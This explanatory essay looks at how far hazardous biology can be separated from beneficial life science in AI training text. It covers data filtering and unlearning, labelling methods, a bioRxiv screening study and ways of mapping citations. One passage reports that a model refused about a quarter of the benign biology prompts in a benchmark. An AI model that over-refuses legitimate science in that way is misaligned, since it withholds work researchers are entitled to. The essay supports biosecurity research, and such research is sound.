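# Measuring how separable hazardous biology is from beneficial life science in text

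## What separability means and why it is measured

Separability is the degree to which the dangerous part of the biological literature could be removed without also removing useful research. Some biological knowledge could help a person cause a pandemic, and scientists published most of it while doing useful work, such as vaccine research. Scientists and policymakers have debated such research for decades. It is now also a practical matter for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who train their models on huge collections of text, including scientific papers, and can choose to leave some of that text out. Whether they could leave out only the dangerous part depends on how separable it is from the rest.

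### Dual-use knowledge and hazardous biology

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, some vaccines, including those for chickenpox, are made by weakening a virus until it causes mild symptoms or none but still protects against later infection. Studying how to weaken a virus is nearly the same activity as studying what makes it virulent. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, report that experiments that weaken pathogens and experiments that strengthen them "use the same methods, equipment, and techniques". Both often occur in one study, and researchers cannot always predict which result they will get. Such papers therefore cannot always be classified as wholly safe or wholly dangerous, because a single paper sometimes contains both kinds of material.

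Questions can be as ambiguous as papers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but a person with worse intentions might ask for it in the same words. The paper places such questions in a grey zone, where harm depends on who is asking and why. A paper in a training collection has no asker, so whoever labels it must go by content alone.

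Hazardous biology is biological knowledge that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm. The term is narrower than "dual-use research", most of which endangers nobody. Reasonable definitions of hazardous biology differ a good deal in what they include.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a policy category for legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to seriously harm public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The United States Government (2026) replaced its DURC policies on 20 July with a Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which moves from a list-based approach to a risk-based one and focuses on "dangerous gain-of-function research", but researchers still use DURC to sort texts. DURC differs from hazardous biology because officials designed it for overseeing research projects, while the hazard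 of a text depends on what it would enable a reader to do.

### Measuring the overlap

Entanglement is the opposite of separability. Hazardous and benign knowledge are entangled when they share papers, methods, vocabulary or citations. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe the overlap in dual-use fields as one of vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. Shared causal structure is probably the hardest of these to separate. A good filter can learn to discount shared words, but the explanation of how an infection takes hold is the same for harmful and beneficial uses.

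Base rate, recall and precision help describe how well a filter separates hazardous texts from benign ones. Suppose an archive holds a million life-science papers, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The base rate, meaning the share of all texts that are hazardous, is 0.1 per cent. A filter flags 5,000 papers, of which 800 are hazardous. Its recall, the share of hazardous texts that it flags, is 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are hazardous, is only 16 per cent, so removing every flagged paper would also remove 4,200 benign ones.

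That loss is only 0.42 per cent of the benign papers in the whole archive, but the wrongly flagged papers are unlikely to come from distant fields such as botany. If they all came from a neighbouring field of 10,000 benign virology papers, that field would lose 42 per cent of its papers.

In a second archive with the same base rate, the hazardous papers might have subjects and wording largely their own. A filter would again catch 800 of them but wrongly flag only 50 other papers, for a precision of 94 per cent. Hazardous papers are equally rare in both archives but separable only in the second, so a low base rate is not evidence of separability.

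### Why a developer might remove text before training

A language model is a program containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can correctly continue a sentence about immune cells, because the patterns that make such sentences predictable include a fair amount of immunology.

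A model does not store its training documents as separate files. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers have no clean way to find one contained piece of information among a model's parameters and delete it. They can instead remove a text from the training data and train a new model without it.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. These measures leave the knowledge in the model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges, so a determined attacker may still reach it. The risk is greater for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, has a poor record. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe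 and colleagues (2026) tested one unlearning method on a model with 800 million parameters and found that a small amount of further training mostly reversed it.

Capability filtering removes texts from the training data so that the model never acquires a particular ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose, distinguishes between preventing the development of a dual-use capability and removing it after pretraining. Prevention is more durable than later removal, but Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough data and computing power could partly restore an ability even in a filtered model.

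The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller program that sorts texts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used one at Anthropic to give every document a harmfulness score, discarded the documents above a chosen threshold, and trained models from scratch on the remainder. A lower threshold raises recall but normally reduces precision. OpenAI did something similar for a released open-weight model. According to the model's documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

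Researchers test such methods by dividing knowledge into a forget set, which the model should lack, and a retain set, the nearby knowledge it should keep. The test is much harder when the two sets are closely related. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues produced models that lacked virology but kept cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rarely used programming language. These subjects have little to do with one another. A biosecurity filter has a harder task because its forget set is part of virology and much of its retain set is the rest of virology.

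Researchers also prefer not to experiment on real hazards, because they could not then publish their data. They often work instead with a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for hazardous biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the subject to forget is medicine. The filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) stay closer to the real hazard. They target what the paper calls biothreat proxy knowledge and measure success with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of about 1,200 questions on knowledge related to biological threats. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post explains that this knowledge is "not unsafe in itself", so the researchers could be fairly open about it. Any proxy may be easier to separate from related subjects than hazardous biology is, in which case the experiment will overstate how well the filter works.

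### Two expectations

People who work on this problem hold two different expectations about what a measurement would find.

One view is that the dangerous part of biology is a tiny, definable fraction. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, write of isolating a "tiny fraction" of information, though they illustrate its size with a conceptual drawing, not a count. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, take a similar view of biological data such as genetic sequences. They sort data into five levels of risk and would place no restrictions on the lowest, which they judge to include the vast majority of biological data. They present the scheme as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

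The other expectation is that removing enough text to matter would also remove a wide range of biology. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has given this as one reason for the company's decision not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Chen and colleagues had earlier called it an open question how precisely anyone could target harmful information, and their experiment gives some support to both expectations. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt the model's performance on ordinary chemistry and biology, but they found no significant loss there at the threshold they chose.

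Both expectations could be true because they concern different amounts of text. The first is about how much text is hazardous, and the second is about how much a developer would have to remove before a model lost the ability to help. The second amount could be far larger if that ability depends on general biology. Removing a small set of hazardous papers might barely affect the rest of the literature and still leave a model nearly as capable as before.

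The narrow and broad views therefore disagree about how much hazardous work overlaps with benign work and what removing it would do. If the narrow view is right in the sense that matters to a developer, hazardous papers should link mainly to one another, a filter should reach high recall without losing much precision, and removing what it flags should weaken the dangerous ability. If the broad view is right, the links should lead mostly to benign work, or the ability should persist until general biology is removed too.

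### Documents, facts and abilities

Much of the confusion about whether hazardous knowledge is separable comes from not specifying what would be separated. The answer may differ for at least three things: documents in the literature, facts within documents, and abilities in a trained model.

Documents are the easiest to study because they have titles, references and wording that a researcher can count. They are separable if the hazardous ones occupy a separate region from the benign ones. Even then, a paper with one hazardous paragraph may have thirty benign ones, and a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the benign paragraphs or keep the hazardous one.

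The same finding may appear in a review, a textbook and a set of lecture notes, so removing the original paper from a model's training data may not remove the finding. This repetition also preserves benign knowledge, since a model can learn from a textbook what it would have learned from a discarded paper. Wybitul suggests that experts break a hazardous subject into components of knowledge and rate how often each is used for harmless or harmful purposes. He concedes that some harmful knowledge might consist entirely of components that are indispensable for harmless work. The hazard would then lie in their combination, and no single component would be worth removing.

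Developers ultimately care about a model's abilities, which are the hardest thing to catalogue in a collection of texts. Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A model may develop a capability from many texts, none of which describes the task. Bogen and colleagues distinguish the information a model observes directly in its training data from the latent patterns it learns across that data, and note that removing the information does not guarantee removing the patterns. In their example, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still end up with a model that produces something very like him.

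Opinions on filtering depend heavily on how closely a model's abilities follow its training data, which is an empirical question. Bloomfield and colleagues openly assume that data produce abilities closely related to their content. They have some evidence, since developers who left viral data out of two biological models found that the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But they add that their scheme would need revision if models learned to generalise well enough from limited kinds of data. The two biological models were models of sequences and proteins, and a language model trained on a great deal of general biology may have more material from which to infer what was left out.

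Lee and colleagues recorded the internal state of a language model with 14 billion parameters just before it answered each question from WMDP-Bio and from an ordinary virology test, then plotted these states in two dimensions. The region that held 90 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions also held 43 per cent of the ordinary virology questions. That is considerable overlap, but the plot compresses 5,120 dimensions into two, and questions that look mixed on it might be separable in the other dimensions. Roland and colleagues accept that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a desirable one, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method".

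A finding about one of these things is therefore weak evidence about the others. Hazardous papers might cluster tightly, yet a model could still infer their contents from textbooks. They might also be scattered throughout virology and still be the only source of some ability. Removing them would then keep a model from gaining that ability, but benign papers would be lost too, and other texts could only partly replace them.

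### The order of work

Researchers first have to label which texts in a sample count as hazardous under a stated definition, and every later figure depends on those labels. They then map the literature, linking papers by their citations and by the similarity of their wording, and use the map to calculate how separate the hazardous papers are from the rest. The map describes only documents, so to learn anything about models' abilities, researchers must compare the result with what happened when developers filtered training data and tested the resulting models. They choose a proxy domain last, because a fair proxy should be about as entangled with its surrounding fields as hazardous biology is, and that entanglement has to be measured before it can be matched.

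## Deciding which texts count as hazardous

Every measurement of separability starts with a set of texts that someone has labelled hazardous, and the choice of label can determine much of the result. Suppose 1,000 papers name a certain pathogen. Of these, 900 describe patients, outbreaks or vaccines, 90 report experiments of a kind that policymakers consider risky, and 10 contain information that would materially help someone cause a pandemic. A crude filter that searches for the pathogen's name would flag all 1,000.

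The filter's precision is 100 per cent if "hazardous" covers all work on the pathogen, 10 per cent if it covers only the risky experiments and the ten most dangerous papers, and 1 per cent if it covers only those ten. Recall is 100 per cent in all three cases. Two researchers could therefore use the same filter on the same papers, and one could report that hazardous biology is perfectly separable while the other reports that it is almost inseparable.

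The perfect score is also circular, because the label and the filter both rely on the pathogen's name. The same problem arises less visibly when researchers pick out hazardous papers by keyword and then map the literature by similarity of wording. Papers that share a keyword tend to sit together on the map whether or not they share a hazard.

### Agents, experiments and tiers of harm

The simplest definition is a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The United States keeps a list of "select agents" whose possession it regulates, and the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls, keeps another. Such lists are clear and easy to follow. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, accept that lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms, but argue against using them to judge what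 an AI model can do. Modern biotechnology often uses parts of one organism to give new traits to another, so the result can be dangerous without involving a listed agent.

A list of agents works no better for labelling texts. It includes a history of an old epidemic but misses a general laboratory method whose description mentions no listed agent. Organisms are also too coarse a unit for classifying knowledge, so Wybitul would divide subjects into components. He is somewhat encouraged by chemistry, where the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention already cover precursors as well as weapons.

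Another approach defines hazard by what an experiment does. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, traces this approach to a 2003 report from the US National Academies, which named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. A federal advisory board introduced the term "dual use research of concern" (DURC) in 2007 because nearly all life science counted as dual-use in the broad sense. In 2024 the US government brought DURC and a second category, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), under one policy.

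Under the US government's July 2026 policy, which replaced the 2024 one, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes closely resemble the list from 2003. Federal agencies may not fund such research, and they may fund borderline projects only after an independent review. The policy covers any biological agent that can harm people, animals or plants, and the older rules on possessing select agents still apply.

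Both conditions require judgement. An experiment has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and experts will differ over what is trivial. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance on such matters. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the policy "broadly defines" its categories, in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, as quoted in a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Such categories can be applied broadly. According to the same report, about half of the 40 projects still suspended from 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research concern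 tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Categories of experiments also fit texts imperfectly. A review article or textbook chapter may explain a dangerous result without reporting any experiment. Purely computational work mostly falls outside the 2026 prohibition, but a paper describing it could still help someone do harm.

Tiers of harm come closer to the question of what a text would enable. Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER, a set of 542 test prompts for checking which biological requests AI models refuse, around three tiers:

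| Tier | Prompts | Content | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow subjects with the highest risk, such as evading biosecurity controls | Remove from training data and refuse to almost everyone |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Benign biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

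Nearly half of the prompts are in the top tier, but that proportion reflects what Marshall and colleagues wanted to test. They argue for gating only a tiny fraction of biology on the grounds that very few of the tens of millions of biomedical research articles concern obtaining, engineering or concealing agents capable of causing a catastrophe. This is plausible, but they did not measure the fraction.

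Biomedical DURC is probably much harder to separate from benign work than the top tier is, because it includes general methods for engineering and measuring viruses that vaccine researchers also use. A developer who removed both tiers would therefore lose far more useful biology than one who removed only the top tier.

Marshall and colleagues describe the present threshold of risk as a gradient, and their results suggest that most of the difficulty lies near it. Of the 52 models they tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of prompts in the upper two tiers, 96.4 per cent. It also answered the smallest share of benign prompts, 76.3 per cent, and its mistaken refusals clustered in themes close to the threshold. Some of those refusals may reflect deliberate caution by the developer, and a cautiously set filter would probably make mistakes near the threshold too.

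### Ways of labelling a text

Keyword matching takes almost no compute per text and gives the same result every time. Because it only checks for listed words, it flags harmless papers that mention a dangerous agent in passing and misses hazardous ones that use other words.

Expert judgement is the most expensive method, and researchers normally use it to check the others. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review that ended in consensus. Marshall and colleagues concede that judgements about risk thresholds remain subjective. A consensus rule may also drop the cases on which experts disagree, which would make the approved examples easier to classify than the literature.

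The main obstacle to expert labelling is volume. At ten minutes per abstract, one expert would need about 8,800 hours to read 53,000 abstracts, which is more than four years of full-time work. A random sample takes less time, but if one paper in a thousand is hazardous, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one. Experts therefore usually need a faster method to select candidates for them, and they don't see the papers it misses.

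Researchers can train a classifier on a limited number of expert labels, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University did for gain-of-function research. The classifier can then label millions of texts with little compute. It will reproduce the experts' mistakes, though, and may also rely on superficial patterns. If most of the hazardous examples concern a handful of viruses, for instance, the easiest pattern to learn is the viruses' names, and the classifier will do little more than filter by keyword.

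A language-model judge scores each text using a written rubric instead of thousands of labelled examples. This normally costs much more than running a small classifier and much less than hiring an expert. The judge can recognise a hazard described in unfamiliar words. However, its scores may change between runs, and one model may apply the same rubric much more strictly than another.

Labellers must also decide whether to label papers, passages or facts. Suppose that each paper in an archive of 1,000 has 40 passages, and that ten papers contain two hazardous passages each. The base rate is 1 per cent by paper but only 0.05 per cent by passage. If another 30 papers in the archive are reviews that repeat the facts in those passages in milder language, labelling by fact must count them too, and the share of papers carrying a hazardous fact rises to 4 per cent. Labelling by fact is the closest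 to what a model might learn. It is also the hardest, because experts must write out the dangerous facts before anyone can look for them.

### Screening bioRxiv

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used keywords and a language-model judge to screen bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. Keywords drawn largely from official lists and policies reduced these to 2,361, or 4.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of them from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered DURC and three covered PEPP. The other five, which the researchers devised and called governance criteria, covered operational details such as precise quantities. The model scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or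 more on any criterion.

If the remaining 1,361 keyword matches contained flagged papers at the same rate, the total would be about 548, or roughly 1 per cent of all the preprints:

0.232 × 2,361 ÷ 52,713 ≈ 0.0104

Sampling error alone would put the figure between about 0.9 and 1.2 per cent. The assumptions behind it are much less certain than that range suggests, because the scored papers were the newest rather than a random selection, and an outbreak can quickly change what virologists write about.

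The estimate also assumes that the keywords missed nothing. To check this, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random preprints that the keywords had excluded, and these averaged only 0.02 across all criteria. That is reassuring, but 500 is a small sample for a rare event. Even if none of the 500 deserved a flag, up to 0.6 per cent of all excluded preprints could deserve one, which would add about 300 papers.

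The most doubtful assumption is that a flag indicates hazardous biology. A score of 3 requires only "clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence", and one PEPP criterion concerns only whether the pathogen could spread widely, so a harmless study of such a pathogen might qualify. The estimate falls under stricter rules. Counting only the 114 papers flagged for DURC gives 0.5 per cent of all preprints, and counting only the 13 flagged under DURC, PEPP and governance criteria together gives 0.06 per cent. The choice of rule changes the base rate about eighteenfold within one study.

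The study had no large-scale human validation, so it is unclear how many of the 232 flags an expert would confirm. If 50 of the 1,000 papers were hazardous and GPT-4.1 flagged all of them along with 182 harmless ones, the total would still be 232, but precision would be 22 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues did measure how consistently GPT-4.1 scored the same paper. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that chance would produce:

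alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two runs each flag 5 papers out of 100 but have only 3 in common, they disagree on 4 per cent of the papers. Chance would produce about 9.5 per cent disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 4/9.5, or about 0.58, even though the runs agree on 96 papers. For a rare label, alpha is more informative than the raw percentage, because two runs that flagged almost nothing would agree on nearly every paper. The study used a version of alpha for ordered scores, which also accounts for how far apart the scores are.

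Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions, which no criterion reached, and at least 0.67 for tentative ones, which eight reached. Agreement was weakest on routes to making or acquiring dangerous agents and on details relevant to weaponisation, which are among the criteria closest to what would help an attacker. The model was more consistent about whether a paper concerned a potential pandemic pathogen, which is much easier to tell from an abstract.

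A perfectly consistent model could still be wrong every time, so comparing judges is more informative. On the keyword-selected papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16, while GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave 0.19. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, because an average of 1.16 is hard to reconcile with the study's charts, in which few papers score even 1 on any given criterion, and because Sharma and colleagues call the papers "screened" in one place and "flagged" in another. But if the gap is close to sixfold, using GPT-OSS 120B as the judge would have produced a much lower base rate.

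The study's control groups do not resolve this disagreement. Besides the 500 excluded bioRxiv preprints, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 from a server devoted mainly to physics, mathematics and computer science, and the average score for this second group was close to zero. This confirms that the judge can tell pathogen research from other subjects. But separability depends on telling hazardous pathogen research from benign pathogen research, which is harder, and a control group for that would need expert labels.

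Using only titles and abstracts could bias the result in either direction. Authors often use an abstract to stress how dangerous a pathogen is, which may cause a harmless paper to be flagged. Operational detail usually appears in the methods section or supplementary files, so a paper with a bland abstract may contain more of it than one with an alarming abstract. The criteria also became outdated quickly, because the study took its DURC and PEPP categories from the 2024 policy, which the government replaced in July.

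### Why other counts differ

Journals are a second source of base rates. In 2003, a group of 32 editors agreed to review manuscripts for potential harm, and Rappert collected some of the later results. The table lists these results alongside the bioRxiv estimates and a survey of US institutions from *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*.

| Source | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | Manuscript received extra biosecurity review | 3 of 16,000 (0.02%) |
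| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | Editors identified dual-use potential in a biological submission | 28 of 74,000 (0.04%) |
| bioRxiv, 2024–2025, strict rule | Preprint flagged under DURC, PEPP and governance criteria together | About 0.06% (extrapolated) |
| bioRxiv, 2024–2025, loose rule | Preprint flagged on any criterion | About 1% (extrapolated) |
| US public institutions | Respondent reported that the workplace conducts DURC | 89 of 209 (43%) |

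The survey result, 43 per cent, is by far the highest because it is a share of institutions. A university with thousands of projects counts if just one of them is DURC, so the share of papers that are DURC could still be tiny.

The loose bioRxiv estimate is about 55 times the microbiology journals' rate, partly because the two sources counted at different stages of screening. Subject matter cannot explain the gap, because a microbiology journal should receive a larger share of pathogen research than a general biology server does. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the society's 16 journals now screen submissions. Software searches for keywords, reviewers work through a set of questions, and flagged manuscripts then go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee of biosecurity specialists. Keyword matches would far outnumber committee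 cases. The figure of 3 in 16,000 comes from near the end of an earlier version of this process, and the bioRxiv flags come from the middle of a comparable one.

Editors also had little reason to flag a paper. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that US policy since 1985 has offered a choice between open publication and classification. Classifying work already done in an open laboratory was impractical, so editors almost always published in full. The Nature group rejected none of its 28 papers on dual-use grounds, and by 2023 the microbiology society's journals had never rejected or redacted a paper for that reason. Many journals may not have checked for dual-use risk at all, since only a minority in the life sciences have written policies on it, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

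Rappert attributes the low counts partly to how reviewers identify and describe risks. Several scientific bodies have argued that researchers know too little about possible misuse to recognise it in their own work. If so, the journal figures are too low. The loose bioRxiv estimate is probably too high for hazardous biology in the strict sense, because so many of its flags require only contextual evidence. The strict estimate is close to the journal figures, but this could easily be a coincidence, since it comes from a language model reading abstracts and the journal figures come from editors handling whole manuscripts.

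The July 2026 policy may eventually provide a better rate. Every applicant for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the proposed work meets the definition. A single review body will publicly report on its recommendations each year and may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. If officials publish the totals, researchers will be able to calculate a rate from a known number of proposals and will have some idea of how many cases applicants missed. That rate would cover only funding proposals in one country, so researchers would still have to adjust it to estimate the rate for published papers.

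### Keeping the labels safe

A list of the most hazardous papers is itself hazardous. The papers may all be public, but finding them among tens of millions takes expertise, and a list would let anyone find them without it. A detailed map of the literature poses the same risk if it identifies individual papers. So does an accurate classifier, since anyone who ran it on an open archive could recreate the list.

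One precaution is to restrict access to the corpus (the collection of texts and labels) so that approved researchers analyse it on a controlled system and take away only summary results. Marshall and colleagues use a simpler restriction for BioTIER, sharing its data on request with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. They also withheld the name of one hazardous theme on which most of the models answered questions freely, because publishing it would have shown readers which dangerous questions to ask.

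Researchers can publish findings without identifying papers by reporting totals for broad categories, as the bioRxiv table above does. Narrow categories need care, because reporting that two hazardous papers on a particular pathogen appeared in a particular year would almost identify them. A sensible rule is to merge any category with fewer than, say, ten papers, and to publish maps as regions rather than individual points. Similarly, the US policy requires the review body to omit from its annual reports anything that might compromise security.

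Tiered access gives more detail to people with a stronger reason to see it. The five risk levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2026 for biological data could serve as a model for labels. Everyone would see the rubrics, error rates and broad totals, verified researchers would also see category-level maps, and only a small vetted group would see the identities of papers. Sharma and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for journals, in which anyone can read abstracts but only authenticated researchers can read detailed methods. Some genomic databases already control access in a similar way.

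Verification also has weaknesses. Marshall and colleagues mention shared credentials, spoofed identities and the difficulty of checking a person's intentions. Wybitul adds that some countries lack the certifications a system might require, which would shut out legitimate scientists there.

Secrecy also makes labels harder to check, and the bioRxiv results show how much they need checking. An independent team with access to the restricted papers could label a random sample without seeing the original labels and publish how often the two sets agree. Readers could then judge how reliable the labels were without learning which papers were labeled hazardous.

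## Mapping the literature by citations and by wording

After labelling the hazardous papers, researchers map the literature to see how closely those papers connect to benign ones. The map is a network in which each point is a paper and each link joins two related papers. Two papers may count as related because one cites the other, because later papers cite them together, because they cite the same earlier work, or because they use similar wording. Depending on the criterion, the same hazardous papers can look isolated from benign work or thoroughly mixed with it.

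### Four ways to link papers

The simplest link is direct citation, which joins two papers when one cites the other. It shows that an author found the earlier paper worth mentioning but not why, so a vaccine study that builds on a risky experiment is linked to that experiment in the same way as an editorial that condemns it. A new paper has links to older papers as soon as it appears, but links from later papers take months or years to accumulate. Direct citation does not connect papers on the same problem that do not cite each other, as is often the case when two teams work at the same time. It also works poorly on a map that covers only a few years, because most of a paper's references then fall outside the map.

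Co-citation joins two papers that a third paper cites together. Small (1973), in *Co-citation in the scientific literature*, introduced it as a simple count:

co-citation count of A and B = number of papers that cite both A and B

A high co-citation count means that later authors often found A and B relevant to the same piece of work, whether or not A's and B's own authors saw a connection. These links are the slowest to appear, because somebody has to read both papers and then publish another. *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (Klavans and Boyack, 2015) reports that 28 per cent of the articles and reviews published in 2010 still had no citations at the end of 2012. Co-citation leaves such papers off the map, so *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) describes it as most suitable for older papers.

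Raw counts also favour famous papers, which collect co-citations simply because so many authors cite them. Small and Sweeney (1985), in *Clustering the Science Citation Index using co-citations*, corrected for this with a cosine formula:

normalised strength = co-citation count ÷ √(citations of A × citations of B)

Suppose that 40 papers cite A, 10 cite B and 8 cite both. The normalised strength is 8/√(40 × 10) = 0.4. Two papers with 400 citations each and 40 in common have a raw count five times as high but a normalised strength of only 0.1. Small and Sweeney report that raw counts biased earlier maps against small research areas. The correction therefore matters for hazardous biology, where topics are probably small.

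Bibliographic coupling instead links two papers that cite the same earlier work. *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers* (Kessler, 1963) used it to group a large number of papers automatically. Kessler counted each shared reference as one unit of coupling, so two papers with six references in common have a coupling strength of six. The link exists as soon as both papers are published, so coupling works much better than co-citation for recent work. It misses papers that have few references or whose references are missing from the database. It also often fails to connect an old paper to a new one on the same subject, because their authors had different literature to cite.

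Widely used laboratory methods complicate both co-citation and coupling. Early co-citation maps left out the most cited biomedical methods papers because they linked large parts of the literature together. In *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, Boyack and Klavans (2010) ignored any reference with more than 500 citations in their collection when they calculated coupling. Excluding these references is sensible for a map of research topics, but hazardous and benign work overlap partly through shared methods, so a researcher who excludes them will probably underestimate the overlap.

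Text similarity needs no citations. The older approach counts the terms that two papers share and gives rare terms more weight. One widely used formula, BM25, weights a term by

log((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of papers and n is the number that contain the term. In a collection of 100,000 papers, a term that appears in half of them has a weight of zero, and a term that appears in 100 of them has a weight of about 6.9 (using natural logarithms). Two virology papers therefore get little credit for both containing "virus" and much more for sharing an unusual technical term.

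In the newer approach, a language model turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The map links papers whose embeddings are close, so it can link two papers that describe the same idea in different words.

Text links are available on the day of publication, but they depend on what authors put in the abstract. They miss a method that two papers share if neither abstract mentions it, and they can wrongly connect papers that use one word in two senses. Some papers also lack an abstract. Of the nearly three million biomedical records Boyack and Klavans collected, 83.5 per cent had an abstract and 81.7 per cent had at least five references, but only 74.9 per cent had both.

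The methods differ a lot in how many papers they leave without any links. *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (Waltman, Boyack and colleagues, 2019) applied all four to about 253,000 cell biology papers from 2007 to 2016. The share of papers left without links was 13.5 per cent for co-citation, 8.5 per cent for direct citation, 0.5 per cent for coupling and close to zero for text. When a method finds no links for a hazardous paper, it provides no information about how separate that paper is from the rest of the literature.

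### From links to clusters

A network of millions of papers is too large to inspect link by link, so researchers divide it into clusters, groups of papers more strongly linked to one another than to the rest. They need a score that measures how good a division is and a procedure that searches for a high-scoring one.

A common score is modularity. It rewards a division for placing more links inside clusters than chance would place there, given how many links each paper has:

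modularity = sum over clusters of [share of all links inside the cluster − (share of all link ends in the cluster)²]

Suppose a network has 100 links and two clusters, with 45 links inside each cluster and 10 between them. Each link has two ends, so each cluster has 100 of the 200 ends, and modularity is 2 × (0.45 − 0.5²) = 0.40. If every paper were in one cluster, all the links would fall inside it, but so would links placed at random, so modularity would be 1 − 1² = 0.

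A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so researchers use search procedures such as the Leiden algorithm. It starts with each paper in its own cluster and moves papers one at a time into neighbouring clusters whenever a move raises the score. It then splits clusters whose parts are poorly connected to each other. Next it merges each resulting part into a single point and repeats the process on the smaller network until no move raises the score.

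The splitting step is the main improvement on the older Louvain algorithm. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25 per cent of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were disconnected, meaning that some papers had no path to the others within their own cluster. This can happen when the algorithm moves a paper that linked two groups to another cluster but leaves both groups in the original one. Louvain could therefore put a hazardous topic in the same cluster as benign work to which it had no connection. Traag and colleagues prove that the Leiden algorithm always produces connected clusters.

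Whether a small hazardous topic gets its own cluster depends heavily on a setting called the resolution. Waltman and colleagues use a score in which the role of this setting, written γ, is easy to see:

quality = sum over all pairs of papers in the same cluster of (link strength − γ)

The clustering score adds the strength of each link between papers in the same cluster and subtracts γ for every pair of papers in that cluster. Suppose 30 hazardous papers have 174 links among themselves and 270 links to a virology cluster of 300 papers, and every link has a strength of 1. Merging the two groups would create 30 × 300 = 9,000 new pairs. If γ is 0.02, the merger adds 270 to the score and subtracts 180, so the hazardous papers join the virology cluster. If γ is 0.05, the merger subtracts 450, so the hazardous papers keep their own cluster. If γ is above 0.4, the hazardous cluster would itself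 start to break up, because only 40 per cent of its 435 internal pairs have a link.

The papers stay the same across these settings. Even when the hazardous topic has its own cluster, 270 of the 444 links that touch it lead to virology. A separate cluster is therefore weak evidence of separability, and a researcher has to count the links, as in the cross-link share.

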